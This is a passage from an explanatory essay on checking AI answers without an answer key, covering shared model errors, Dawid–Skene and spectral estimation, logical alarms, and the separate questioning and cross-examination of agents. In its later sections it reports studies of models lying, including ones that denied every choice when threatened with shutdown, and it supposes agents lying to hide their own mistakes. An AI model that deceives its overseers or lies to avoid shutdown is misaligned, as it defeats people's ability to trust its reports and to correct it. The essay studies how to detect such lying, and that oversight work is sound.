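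To find out why wrong answers match so often, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed Ding's data. They used some of the runs to estimate how popular each wrong answer to a question was. They then simulated independent answers with those preferences and compared the result with a run they had left out. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in wrong runs on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. In their own tests of five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Most false agreement can therefore be explained by runs independently choosing the same tempting wrong answer.

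### Comparing different models

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether its answers vary. Comparing it with another model can also expose a mistake it makes every time, as long as the other model doesn't make the same one. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10, about twice as many as their general preferences for certain letters would predict. Flagging questions where the two models disagreed would have caught the other 5 and every question that only one model got wrong, but missed those 10.

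Sampling each model repeatedly would probably not have exposed the ten shared errors either. On those wrong answers, self-agreement averaged about 85% for GPT-4.1 and about 78% for the Claude models. Neither comparing models nor resampling one reveals a confident shared error, because each model strongly prefers the same wrong answer and so tends to agree both with itself and with the others.

Newer models can share a view that people reject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classified pupils' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. Cohen's kappa was 0.76–0.78 between the models, but only 0.52–0.60 between each model and the human consensus. Deciding what a pupil has misunderstood is partly a matter of judgement, so a model that differed from the human label was not necessarily wrong. But a warning based on disagreement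 between the models would have missed many of the cases that the human graders would have disputed.

Asking the models how confident they are may add less than it seems to. When all five models Lenz tested rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, their verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims. When at least one rated its confidence at 6 or lower, the figure was 54%. Confidence helped predict agreement, but without an answer key Lenz could not test whether it predicted the truth. A principal who demands both agreement and high confidence may be applying much the same test twice.

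### Where to send a flagged question

A warning helps only if flagged questions go to something more reliable. In *Agreement Before Diversity*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent them to other models. In their system, one model answers each question three times, and if all three answers match, the system keeps the first. Otherwise, four other models also answer, and a final model call combines the candidate answers into a new one.

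On 180 GPQA questions, the three answers matched on 132. The system scored 75.0%, compared with 68.9% for the model's first answer alone, 72.8% for a vote among nine of its answers, and 72.2% for combining the models' answers on every question. It got only four more questions right than the vote and five more than combining every time, so either lead could be luck. It averaged 4.3 model calls per question, compared with nine for the vote and six for combining every time.

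Matching answers were not always right. On eight of the 132 questions, the system kept a wrong answer when combining would have produced the right one. On thirteen, it kept a right answer that combining would have spoiled. If q is the share of questions with matching answers, and a and b are the accuracies of the kept and combined answers on those questions, the gain over combining every time is

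q(a − b)

Here that is 0.733 × 3.8, or 2.8 percentage points. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that their formulas can guide the use of the system on new tasks without labelled examples. But a principal without an answer key can measure only q. They can't tell whether a is larger than b, so they don't know whether keeping the matching answers helps at all.

The same system also attempted 175 programming tasks, but the three answers matched on only three of the tasks. It compared programs as text, and two programs that do the same job rarely have the same text. Disagreement measured this way occurred on almost every task, so it could not separate doubtful answers from sound ones. Running the programs and comparing their output would be a better test of agreement.

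Sending doubtful questions to a larger model can even give worse results than using one model for every question. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement questions from cheaper GPT-4.1 models to more expensive ones. It answered at most 36% of GPQA questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40% correctly.

It is better to send flagged answers to a person who has access to an independent check, if the cost is acceptable. In the thousand-question example, half the flagged answers are wrong, so a $20 check is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer would cost more than $40. A person who can only read the answers and give an opinion helps less. Lenz notes that human annotators in AVeriTeC, a standard collection of fact-checked claims, agreed with a kappa of only 0.62, so another person might well have ruled differently on the same claim.

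## Estimating each source's accuracy without an answer key

To weight a vote properly, a principal has to know how accurate each source is. The principal can't learn this from one question, but can sometimes estimate it from the sources' answers to many questions, even if nobody knows the right answer to any of them.

Suppose the company in the vanished-records case has a backlog of 1,000 yes/no questions about past changes to its software, such as whether a particular update slowed the website. Half of the true answers are yes. Three AI agents, sources 1, 2 and 3, answer every question. They are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are conditionally independent. The owner sees only their answers.

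### Grading against a guess

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of doctors whose decisions nobody could check. Their method starts with a guess at the answer key, grades the doctors against that guess, and uses the grades to improve the guess.

On average, the three sources would be unanimous on 510 of the 1,000 questions. Source 1 would be the only dissenter on 110, source 2 on 150 and source 3 on 230. The owner then takes these steps:

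1. Guess the truths. The owner treats every majority answer as correct.
2. Estimate the accuracies. Source 1 differs from the majority on 110 questions, so its estimated accuracy is 89%. Sources 2 and 3 get 85% and 77%.
3. Reweight. The owner puts these accuracies into Bayes' rule to find how likely each majority answer is to be right. If source 3 is the dissenter, the probability is 93%. If source 1 is, it is only 70%.
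4. Repeat. The owner grades the sources again, now with partial credit. On the 110 questions where source 1 stood alone, it gets credit for 30%, or 33 right answers. The new estimates are 88%, 82% and 72%.

Further rounds bring the estimates to 90%, 80% and 70%. By then, the majority's chance of being right when source 1 disagrees with the other two has fallen to 51%, so the owner should treat those 110 questions as undecided.

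The full Dawid–Skene model gives each source a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often it gives each possible answer for each true answer. This lets the model account for a source that says yes too readily. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, a 2026 study of AI judges, describes this form of the model, which estimates a matrix for each judge and the overall frequency of each true answer, and assumes that the judges' answers are independent given the true answer.

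Statisticians call this alternation between guessing and grading *expectation–maximisation*, or EM. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) point out in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that EM guarantees only a local maximum, a solution that fits the answers better than similar solutions but may not be the best overall. A poor first guess can therefore lead to poor final estimates.

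### Reading accuracy from agreement rates

The owner can also calculate the accuracies directly. It helps to rescale each one as

a = 2 × accuracy − 1

so that a perfect source has an a of 1, a coin flip has 0 and a source that is always wrong has −1. Two sources agree on a yes/no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are conditionally independent, it follows that

2 × agreement rate − 1 = a₁ × a₂

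Sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, sources 1 and 3 on 66%, and sources 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve source 1 and dividing by the third cancels a₂ and a₃, which leaves a₁ squared. So

a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24) = 0.8

and source 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for source 2 and 70% for source 3. Two sources would not be enough, because an agreement rate of 74% could also come from two sources that are each right about 85% of the time.

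Jaffe and colleagues extend this idea to larger groups, to questions where yes and no are not equally common, and to sources that are better at recognising one than the other. They record each yes as +1 and each no as −1, then calculate the covariance of every pair of sources, which measures how far their answers vary together. Under conditional independence, the covariance of sources i and j is vᵢ × vⱼ, where

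vᵢ = √(1 − b²) × (2πᵢ − 1)

Here πᵢ is the average of source i's accuracy on questions whose true answer is yes and its accuracy on the others, and b is the share of true answers that are yes minus the share that are no. Each source has one value of v, and together these values have to account for all the covariances. The owner can find them from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which is why the method is called *spectral*. A similar calculation on groups of three sources yields b. The owner can then work out each source's two accuracies from b, its value of v and the share of questions it answers yes.

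Jaffe and colleagues tested the method on 19,000 telescope records, using ten classifiers, each trained on a different random set of 200 examples. Votes weighted by the estimated accuracies beat a simple majority vote, although the classifiers' errors were not perfectly independent.

All these estimates need a lot of questions. With 100 questions, chance alone would typically throw the estimate of source 1's accuracy off by about 8 percentage points. With 1,000, the error would be about 2.5 points. With the answer key, 100 questions would be enough to get within about 3 points.

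### A good panel and its mirror image

Now suppose the three sources are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Their values of a are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. The products are still 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the sources agree as often as before, as with the 70% and 30% sources in the discussion of Condorcet's theorem. Each pattern of yes and no answers is also as common as before. The owner can't tell this panel from one that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, however many questions the sources answer.

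In the calculation, a₁² is 0.64, so a₁ could be either 0.8 or −0.8. Jaffe and colleagues choose between the two solutions by assuming that most sources are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* picks the solution that better matches the majority vote, which is roughly equivalent.

That assumption is reasonable for ordinary questions and competent sources. It is much less safe for questions chosen because AI models get them wrong, or for sources that may be coordinating their lies.

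Knowing roughly how many true answers are yes can also identify the right solution, because the mirror image reverses every true answer. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) gives the example of classifiers that sort American tax records by whether someone earns more than $50,000. High earners are the minority, so a solution that makes them the majority must be wrong. This doesn't help the owner, because the backlog is half yes and half no in both solutions.

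### How shared errors reverse the ranking

Suppose sources 2 and 3 run on related models, while source 1 still errs independently. Sources 2 and 3 are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but they are now both wrong on 15% of the questions instead of 6%. They therefore agree 80% of the time instead of 62%, and the product for that pair rises from 0.24 to 0.60.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimate if 2 and 3 err independently | Estimate if 2 and 3 share errors |
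|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The formula now ranks the best source last. It treats the extra agreement between sources 2 and 3 as a sign of accuracy, and it scores source 1 lower because source 1 often disagrees with both.

A vote weighted by these estimates would always follow source 2, because its weight is larger than the other two combined. It would be right 80% of the time, compared with 83% for an unweighted majority and 90% for source 1 alone. The owner would also be far too confident in the majority on the 200 of the 1,000 questions where source 1 disagrees with both of the others. The estimates imply that the majority is right on 98% of those questions, but it is right on about a third.

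More questions would only make the owner more confident in the wrong figures. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate judges' reliability and models' quality together. They warn that extra data can make an evaluation "more confidently wrong" if the method of combining verdicts rests on a false assumption.

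A fourth source can reveal that some sources share errors without revealing which ones. Suppose source 4 is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the rest. The owner now has six agreement rates, and no set of four accuracies fits them all if every source errs independently, so some sources must share errors. But at least two explanations match the observed frequency of every pattern of answers. In one, sources 2 and 3 share errors, and the four accuracies are 90%, 80%, 70% and 80%. In the other, sources 1 and 4 share errors, and the accuracies are 75%, 97%, 82% and 69%. To choose between them, the owner would need outside information, such as which sources run on related models.

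### Impossible estimates

When sources share many of their errors, the formula can give impossible results. If sources 2 and 3 agreed on 88% of the questions, it would put source 2's accuracy at 103%.

Corrada-Emmanuel proposes using such failures as a warning. His 2023 paper solves the three-source case exactly for yes/no questions, allowing each source one accuracy when the true answer is yes and another when it is no. That makes seven unknowns, including the share of true answers that are yes. Three sources can produce eight patterns of answers, and because the shares of the eight must add up to 100%, they supply seven independent figures. If the errors are independent, exactly two solutions fit, and they are mirror images. If the solution instead contains an accuracy above 100% or the square root of a negative number, the errors on that test were not independent. (On a short test, that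 could be due to chance.)

Grading the sources against the majority never gives such a warning, because the result is always a plausible percentage. In the example where sources 2 and 3 agree 80% of the time, this method would give the three sources 80%, 94% and 86%, again putting the best source last.

In experiments on three public data sets, Corrada-Emmanuel trained groups of three classifiers on different features of the data. He discarded groups that gave impossible results or whose estimates failed a further consistency test. The remaining estimates were sometimes within 1 percentage point of the truth, but even small correlations remained a problem.

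Departures from independence matter most when a source is close to guessing, which Corrada-Emmanuel calls a blind spot. Suppose three sources are right 90%, 80% and 52% of the time. If sources 2 and 3 agree just one percentage point more often than independence implies, the estimate for source 1 drops from 90% to 80%. Adding a very weak source to a panel can therefore spoil the estimates for the good sources.

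### What logic alone can rule out

Corrada-Emmanuel's later work on disagreeing experts uses the experts' answers to find which scores are impossible, rather than to estimate each expert's accuracy. It makes no assumption about how their errors are related.

In his simplest example, one source answers ten yes-or-no questions. An *evaluation* consists of three numbers: how many questions have yes as the true answer, how many of those the source got right, and how many of the others it got right. Before anyone sees the source's answers, 286 evaluations are possible.

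Suppose the source says yes four times and no six times. It can't have been right about more than four yeses or six noes, which reduces the number of evaluations to 210. The counts must also add up. For example, suppose an evaluation says that seven of the true answers are yes, and that the source was right on three of its yeses and one of its noes. Its other five noes were wrong, so the true answers to those questions are yes. With the three correct yeses, that makes eight, not seven, so this evaluation is impossible. Removing all such cases leaves 35.

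Those 35 still include every total score from zero to ten. The principal therefore can't learn anything about a single source's overall accuracy from its answers unless they know something about the key. For example, if they knew that six of the true answers were yes, they could conclude that the source had at most eight right.

With two judges, the same reasoning can provide an alarm that at least one is not accurate enough. Corrada-Emmanuel used judgments of 25 pairs of AI answers from MT-Bench. The benchmark's authors, voting together, judged the first answer better in 5 pairs, the second better in 10, and the two tied in 10. GPT-4 judged the first better in 4, the second better in 18, and the two tied in 3. The principal chooses a minimum accuracy that both judges must reach on each type of pair. If no possible answer key would let both judges reach that minimum on every type, at least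 one judge has fallen short on at least one type.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any required accuracy above about 46% would raise the alarm. That figure appears too low. Suppose the first answer was truly better in 6 pairs, the second in 15, and 4 were ties. GPT-4 could have been right on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4. The authors could have been right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4. Both judges would then be right on at least two thirds of each type, so a requirement of 50% should not raise the alarm.

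The actual limit comes from the smaller of the two judges' counts for each verdict, which are 4, 10 and 3. These add up to 17, so the judges can't both be right on more than 17 ÷ 25 = 68% of every type. Because the counts are whole numbers, the highest accuracy they can both reach is two thirds, and the alarm is valid for any requirement above that.

Even a valid alarm doesn't show which judge failed, on which type of pair, or how badly. GPT-4 recognised only about 14% of the ties that human experts identified, which is far lower than anyone could prove from the counts.

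If the alarm doesn't go off, the principal learns very little. Two judges that give each verdict equally often will never trigger it, even if they disagree on every pair. Comparing their verdicts pair by pair would catch this case through the disagreement bound, but no comparison can detect errors that both judges make.

The alarm also assumes that a correct answer key exists. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests using this limitation when the human experts who create a key disagree. Researchers who publish such a key should also report the highest accuracy that all the experts could have reached, given their disagreements. For example, the 80% agreement among MT-Bench's experts doesn't show how competent they could be on each type of question.

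### Constraints between questions

Sometimes the principal knows that certain answers can't all be true. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use two kinds of constraint. *Mutual exclusion* means that nothing can belong to both of two categories, such as "city" and "animal". *Subsumption* means that everything in one category also belongs to another, as every cat is an animal. If one classifier labels Paris a city and another labels it an animal, at least one of them is wrong.

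Their method combines these constraints with rules that a classifier's answer matches the truth unless the classifier has made an error. A program then searches for the true answers and error rates that violate the rules least. The method also assumes, less strongly, that classifiers tend to be right, which helps to exclude the mirror image.

Platanios and colleagues tested the method on six classifiers that sorted about 554,000 noun phrases into seven mutually exclusive categories. Its estimates of the six error rates were off by a total of 15 percentage points, compared with 24 for grading against the majority. With eleven categories and both kinds of constraint, the totals were 18 and 30 points.

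They also ran a similar test without constraints, in which the Dawid–Skene model did worse than a simple majority vote despite being more elaborate. Its estimates were off by a total of 7 points, while grading against the majority was off by only half a point.

Constraints can sometimes rule out the mirror image without any assumption about the agents' competence. Suppose the owner knows that exactly one of ten changes caused the loss, and asks each agent about every change. Each agent says yes once and no nine times. If those answers were reversed, nine changes would have caused the loss, which contradicts what the owner knows.

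But a constraint exposes only answers that contradict it. If all three agents blame X and clear the other nine changes, their answers are consistent even if X is not to blame.

### Results with language models

In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) tested how well these methods combine scores from AI judges. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, scored news summaries, chatbot replies and translations. Ahn then measured how closely the ranking from the combined scores matched the ranking from human ratings, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

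On 1,600 summaries, Dawid–Skene reached 0.555, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. On samples of 50 summaries, the gain almost disappeared, at 0.529 against 0.526. With a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene estimates a 25-cell table for each judge, and 50 summaries leave most cells nearly empty. Ahn's own method, AGORA, reached 0.550 on the samples of 50. It describes each judge with five numbers, one for how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality and four for the cutoffs between adjacent scores.

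Ahn had deliberately chosen judges of uneven quality, which leaves more for weighting to correct. Across 30 random panels, again with 50 summaries, AGORA averaged 0.518, compared with 0.510 for a plain average and 0.501 for Dawid–Skene. A principal with few questions and judges of similar quality would lose little by averaging the judges' scores.

AGORA still treats the judges as conditionally independent given each item's quality. If several judges share a bias, such as a preference for long summaries, the method could overestimate their reliability because they agree.

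*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that weighting models' votes could improve accuracy only a little because the models shared errors. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the right answer. On one set of 1,000 items, the models' majority was right 72% of the time. With a rough adjustment for item difficulty, Kohli estimates that it would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently.

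Across four data sets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted votes closed at most 11% of this kind of gap, even with access to the correct answers. For a gap of 22 points, that would be an improvement of about 2.4 points. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong, and no weighting can recover an answer that none of them gave. (Some of these items may have been ambiguous, since Kohli deliberately included ones on which the human annotators disagreed.)

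Estimates without an answer key can be very good when wrong answers are less likely to match. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) asked four commercial models which way each letter E pointed on an eye chart. They compared each model's accuracy with how often it matched the models' consensus. In its faster mode, for example, Gemini matched the consensus on 44.2% of letters and was right on 43.0%. Across eight combinations of model and mode, the two measures had a correlation of 0.998.

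The models tended to make different mistakes. Claude often read an upward-pointing E as pointing down, while Gemini more often read it as pointing right. The consensus was probably correct on nearly every letter, so it was almost as good as an answer key. As in Ding's tests, a model's consistency with itself was a poor guide to its accuracy. When every E on a chart pointed the same way, Gemini's faster mode reported a single direction for the whole chart on 96% of attempts, but that direction was often wrong.

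### Adding a few known answers

A principal who can check a few questions can often repair these estimates. Ruling out the mirror image takes very few checks. Suppose the owner pays an engineer to find the true answers to five of the 1,000 questions and uses them to grade source 1. If the source is right 90% of the time, it has a 99% chance of getting at least three of the five right. If it is right only 10% of the time, the chance is less than 1%.

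Shared errors take more checking. Suppose again that sources 2 and 3 agree 80% of the time, so that the formula ranks source 1 last. The owner grades source 1 on 100 checked questions, and it gets 90 right. Its a is therefore 0.8. The owner can now divide source 1's products with the other two by 0.8:

a₂ = 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6

a₃ = 0.32 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4

These correspond to accuracies of 80% and 70%, which are correct. The calculation doesn't use the misleading agreement between sources 2 and 3. It also reveals their shared errors, because they agree more often than the 62% expected of independent sources with these accuracies. Luck doesn't affect the result much. If source 1 had got only 87 right, the estimates for the other two would have been 82% and 72%.

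This works only if source 1 errs independently of the others, which the owner can roughly check with the same 100 questions. If it does, source 2 should be wrong on about two of the ten questions that source 1 got wrong. If source 2 is wrong on seven or eight, the owner should grade every source directly.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they have no perfect test for a disease. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) applies their methods to classifiers. The results of two tests on one group of patients aren't enough to determine how common the disease is and how accurate each test is on people with and without it. Researchers can add earlier evidence about one of the tests, or they can test a second group in which the disease is more or less common. The second approach, which Hui and Walter published in 1980, requires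 each test's accuracy to be the same in both groups. The owner might use routine updates as one group and risky updates as the other, but the method would fail if the agents found the risky ones harder to judge.

Known answers can also correct a judge's overall score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating two rates from examples that humans have marked: how often the judge accepts a right answer (q₁) and how often it rejects a wrong one (q₀). If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, the share that is truly right is

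(p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For example, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones might accept 60% of a system's answers. The formula gives an accuracy of (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%, so the judge's raw score is 10 points too high.

A good record on old questions may not carry over to new ones, so the owner should have an engineer check a random sample of questions from the backlog, even though using solved cases would cost less.

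## Questioning the systems separately

The owner of the vanished records has one incident to explain, and three answers to one question are too few to estimate any agent's accuracy. But the owner can ask each agent more questions about the same weekend. Detectives interview suspects who share an alibi separately, ask each for details the group is unlikely to have agreed on beforehand, and compare the answers.

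To question AI agents separately, the owner would open a new session for each one and block shared files and messages, so that no agent can learn what another has answered. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the owner can't tell from the contradiction alone whether the agent that gave it was mistaken or lying.

### Three details

Suppose agents A and B both report that they watched the script in change X delete the records on Saturday night. The owner asks each agent which of four customer tables shrank first, which of four warnings appeared, and which of four staff accounts was active at the time.

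If both agents watched, their answers will usually match, though one may have misread a line or kept poor notes. Say they match on each detail 90% of the time, and a slip on one detail doesn't make a slip on another more likely. They then match on all three with probability 0.9³, or 73%. If both invented the story and each picks its details at random, they match on each detail a quarter of the time and on all three with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%. Three matches are therefore about 47 times as likely if both watched as if both invented the story (0.729 ÷ 0.0156).

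But A and B may be copies of one model, and copies tend to invent the same things. If two lying copies match on each detail 80% of the time, they match on all three 51% of the time, so three matches favour honesty by only 1.4 to 1. An owner who started at even odds would be 59% sure that the agents were honest, compared with 98% in the first case.

| Details that match | Honest agents | Independent liars | Lying copies |
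|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 1.6% | 51.2% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 42.2% | 9.6% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 42.2% | 0.8% |

Honest agents differ on at least one detail 27% of the time, so a single mismatch is poor evidence of lying. It is even slight evidence, by 1.7 to 1, that the agents are honest rather than lying independently.

Asking more questions helps, but slowly if the agents are copies of one model. The owner would typically need about 105 questions of this kind to reach odds of 47 to 1 in favour of honest agents over lying copies. Using different models takes fewer questions. In the random-string test by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, the most similar pair of models would match on about 51% of four-option questions that have no right answer. Two liars that matched that often would agree on all three details 13% of the time, so three matches would favour honesty by more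 than 5 to 1.

To estimate how often liars would give matching details, the owner can tell copies of the same model to make up an account of a similar incident and count how often their details match. This doesn't require an answer key. The estimate may be off if the agents lie differently when they have a real reason to.

None of these ratios measures whether X caused the loss. The comparison separates agents that report what they found from agents that made up their findings, but two honest agents that misread the same screen would also give matching, false reports.

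### What research on suspects shows

In this example, the liars had not prepared the details they invented. If they had, the ratio could fall to 1. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) found only 20 studies of what lying groups say, most of them about pairs. Honest groups seldom prepare, because they expect their accounts to match anyway. Lying groups agree on a simple story and keep their answers vague, so their accounts are often as consistent as honest ones.

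Unexpected questions are meant to break this pattern. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people who either had eaten lunch together or were pretending that they had. The lying pairs gave less consistent answers than the honest ones, but only to questions about space and time, such as where they had sat relative to the front door, and not to general questions about what they had done in the restaurant.

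But an interviewer may not notice the difference. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018), 60 students fetched boxes from a building across campus, while another 60 only pretended they had. Interviewers who asked unexpected questions were no better than chance at spotting the liars, though with 40 interviews for each type of question, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain. People who later read the transcripts did judge more accurately when the questions had been unexpected.

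Parkhouse and Ormerod also cite a reanalysis of earlier research on interview methods that make lying harder. Statistical comparisons of the transcripts classified 78% of cases correctly, compared with 62% for human judges. A principal who questions AI systems normally has full transcripts and would do better to compare them point by point than to trust an impression formed during the conversation.

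Honest people's accounts also change from one telling to the next. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice, with different cues each time. Details in both accounts were 95% accurate, details people dropped the second time were 93% accurate, and details they added were 87% accurate. Contradictory details were rare and only 49% accurate. An interviewer who distrusted a witness for adding or leaving out a detail would therefore discard mostly accurate information.

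Liars often try to repeat their first account exactly. According to *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, this is probably why earlier studies found them no less consistent over repeated interviews than honest people. In its experiment, suspects did not know there would be a second interview and had to answer focused questions quickly. Under those conditions, the liars were less consistent and more evasive.

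This research relies on the fact that an honest person can remember the restaurant, while a liar has to invent one. That difference may not hold for AI agents. An honest agent may retain only its notes and part of its earlier conversation. If the owner asks about anything else, it may invent an answer as readily as a liar would, and the match rate for honest agents could fall far below 90%. The owner should ask about things the agents would have had to see to do their work, and accept "I don't know" as an answer.

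### Contradictions within one source's answers

The owner can also look for contradictions in the answers of a single agent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use rules that the right answers to related questions must satisfy, even when nobody knows those answers. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through.

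A source that breaks such a rule has given at least one wrong answer, but the rule doesn't show which one. If a source contradicts itself on 20% of separate question pairs, at least 10% of its answers to those questions are wrong, as is the case when two sources disagree.

The principal doesn't have to be as capable as the source to apply these checks. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling isn't possible. Yet the program's rating changed by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In another test, the program's estimate of a player's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the player made the move it recommended.

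Language models did much worse. GPT-4 estimated the chance of an event and, separately, the chance that the event would not happen. The two should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, it was off by that much in 52.6%. When GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, it denied 78 of them bail that it would have granted if their criminal records had been worse.

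Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may do better on these checks, but that would not make them consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, its failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. With only 104 questions, that rise could be chance, but the improvement on opposites did not carry over. A principal should therefore prefer checks that the source's developer is unlikely to have trained it to pass.

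In the vanished-records case, the owner could ask agent A when the records began to disappear and, in a new session, when the script in change X started. If A's answers put the loss before the script, A has contradicted its own explanation that X caused the loss. If the times are consistent, the owner has learned little, because these checks detect only inconsistency, and an agent that sincerely but wrongly blames X may have misread both times in the same way.

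### Cross-examination by another model

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses a second language model, the examiner, to do the work of writing good checks. The examiner reads a claim and writes questions about it for the model that made the claim. It can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds and then rules the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera, but when the examiner asked it directly who the Greek god of marriage was, it answered Hymenaeus.

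ChatGPT examined its own claims this way on four sets of factual questions, with one prompt for the examiner and another for the witness. A majority vote over three examinations caught 76–84% of the false claims, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 18–36%. Since the examiner and witness had the same knowledge, the improvement came from the extra questions.

The result is less reassuring for a principal who acts on the claims the examiner accepts. On PopQA, one of the four sets, about 54% of ChatGPT's claims were false. The examiner rejected 84% of those false claims, and 87% of its rejections were correct. Out of 1,000 claims, it would accept about 475, and nearly one in five of those would be false.

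Witnesses supported many of the false claims that passed with other false claims. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the witness had given at least one wrong answer during questioning. For example, one witness claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each. The two answers were consistent with each other because both are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each.

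Cross-examination finds false claims that conflict with a model's other claims. It tends to miss false claims that are consistent with them, and an examiner running on the same model is especially likely to produce the same errors.

It is also weak evidence about lying. Cohen and colleagues had models produce false answers on purpose, and ChatGPT, again with three examinations, rejected 87–99% of them. But the witness was told only to answer questions about its claim, so it had no reason to maintain the falsehood. Agent C would have a reason to maintain it if it had named Y to hide its own mistake.

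### Copies of one conversation

Human suspects remember what an interviewer has already asked and can adjust their story. The principal can prevent an AI system from doing this by copying the conversation at any point and asking each copy a different question.

Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, tested this with a guessing game. A model secretly chose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answered a few general questions about it. The researchers then copied the conversation once for each object and asked in each copy whether that object was the chosen one. A model that has chosen an object and answers honestly says yes in exactly one copy. If the model says no in every copy, at least one answer is false.

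Each model played 300 games under each of three conditions. With no penalty for being found out, no model denied every object. When the prompt said only that a yes would lose the game, each model did so in at most 1.3% of games. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, and GPT-4o in none.

The contradiction alone proves only that the model was inconsistent. The comparison between conditions points to deception, because a model that had simply lost track of its choice should have done so without the threat too. But the measure is rough. The game required the model to restate its chosen object in every reply, and a copy could have switched objects before saying no, which would break the rules but not be a lie about its current choice. GPT-4o's score also doesn't prove that it was honest, because a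 model that says yes to the wrong object passes the test.

The owner could use the same method on agent C by asking one copy whether C ran the storage move before midnight and another whether C ran it at midnight or later. If C did run the move and both copies say no, one of the answers must be false.

### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

A competent liar may leave no contradictions, so *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looked for changes in how a model behaves after lying. It counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer under ordinary conditions. Asking about the lie directly was little use, because GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of cases without being told to.

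The detector asks 48 fixed yes/no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some are about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some ask about simple facts, and some have no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The detector resets the conversation after each question so that no reply influences the next. A statistical model then turns the replies into a probability of lying. It was trained on 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers, minus a portion kept for testing.

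Pacchiardi and colleagues report how often the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would achieve 0.5. The figure was close to 1 for lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell. It was 0.76 in scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a dog of an unhealthy breed. When a model had agreed with a user's wrong answer, the figure was 0.42, worse than guessing.

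The detector seems to respond to a model's readiness to go on lying. When the researchers replaced an honest model's right answers with wrong ones, the detector's score stayed low. It can give a high score to a model that has been told to lie but hasn't yet, and a low score to one that lied once and was then told to be truthful. So it is closer to a test of intent than cross-examination is, but it would not catch an honest mistake. The owner would also need examples of known lies and honest answers to decide what score counts as suspicious.

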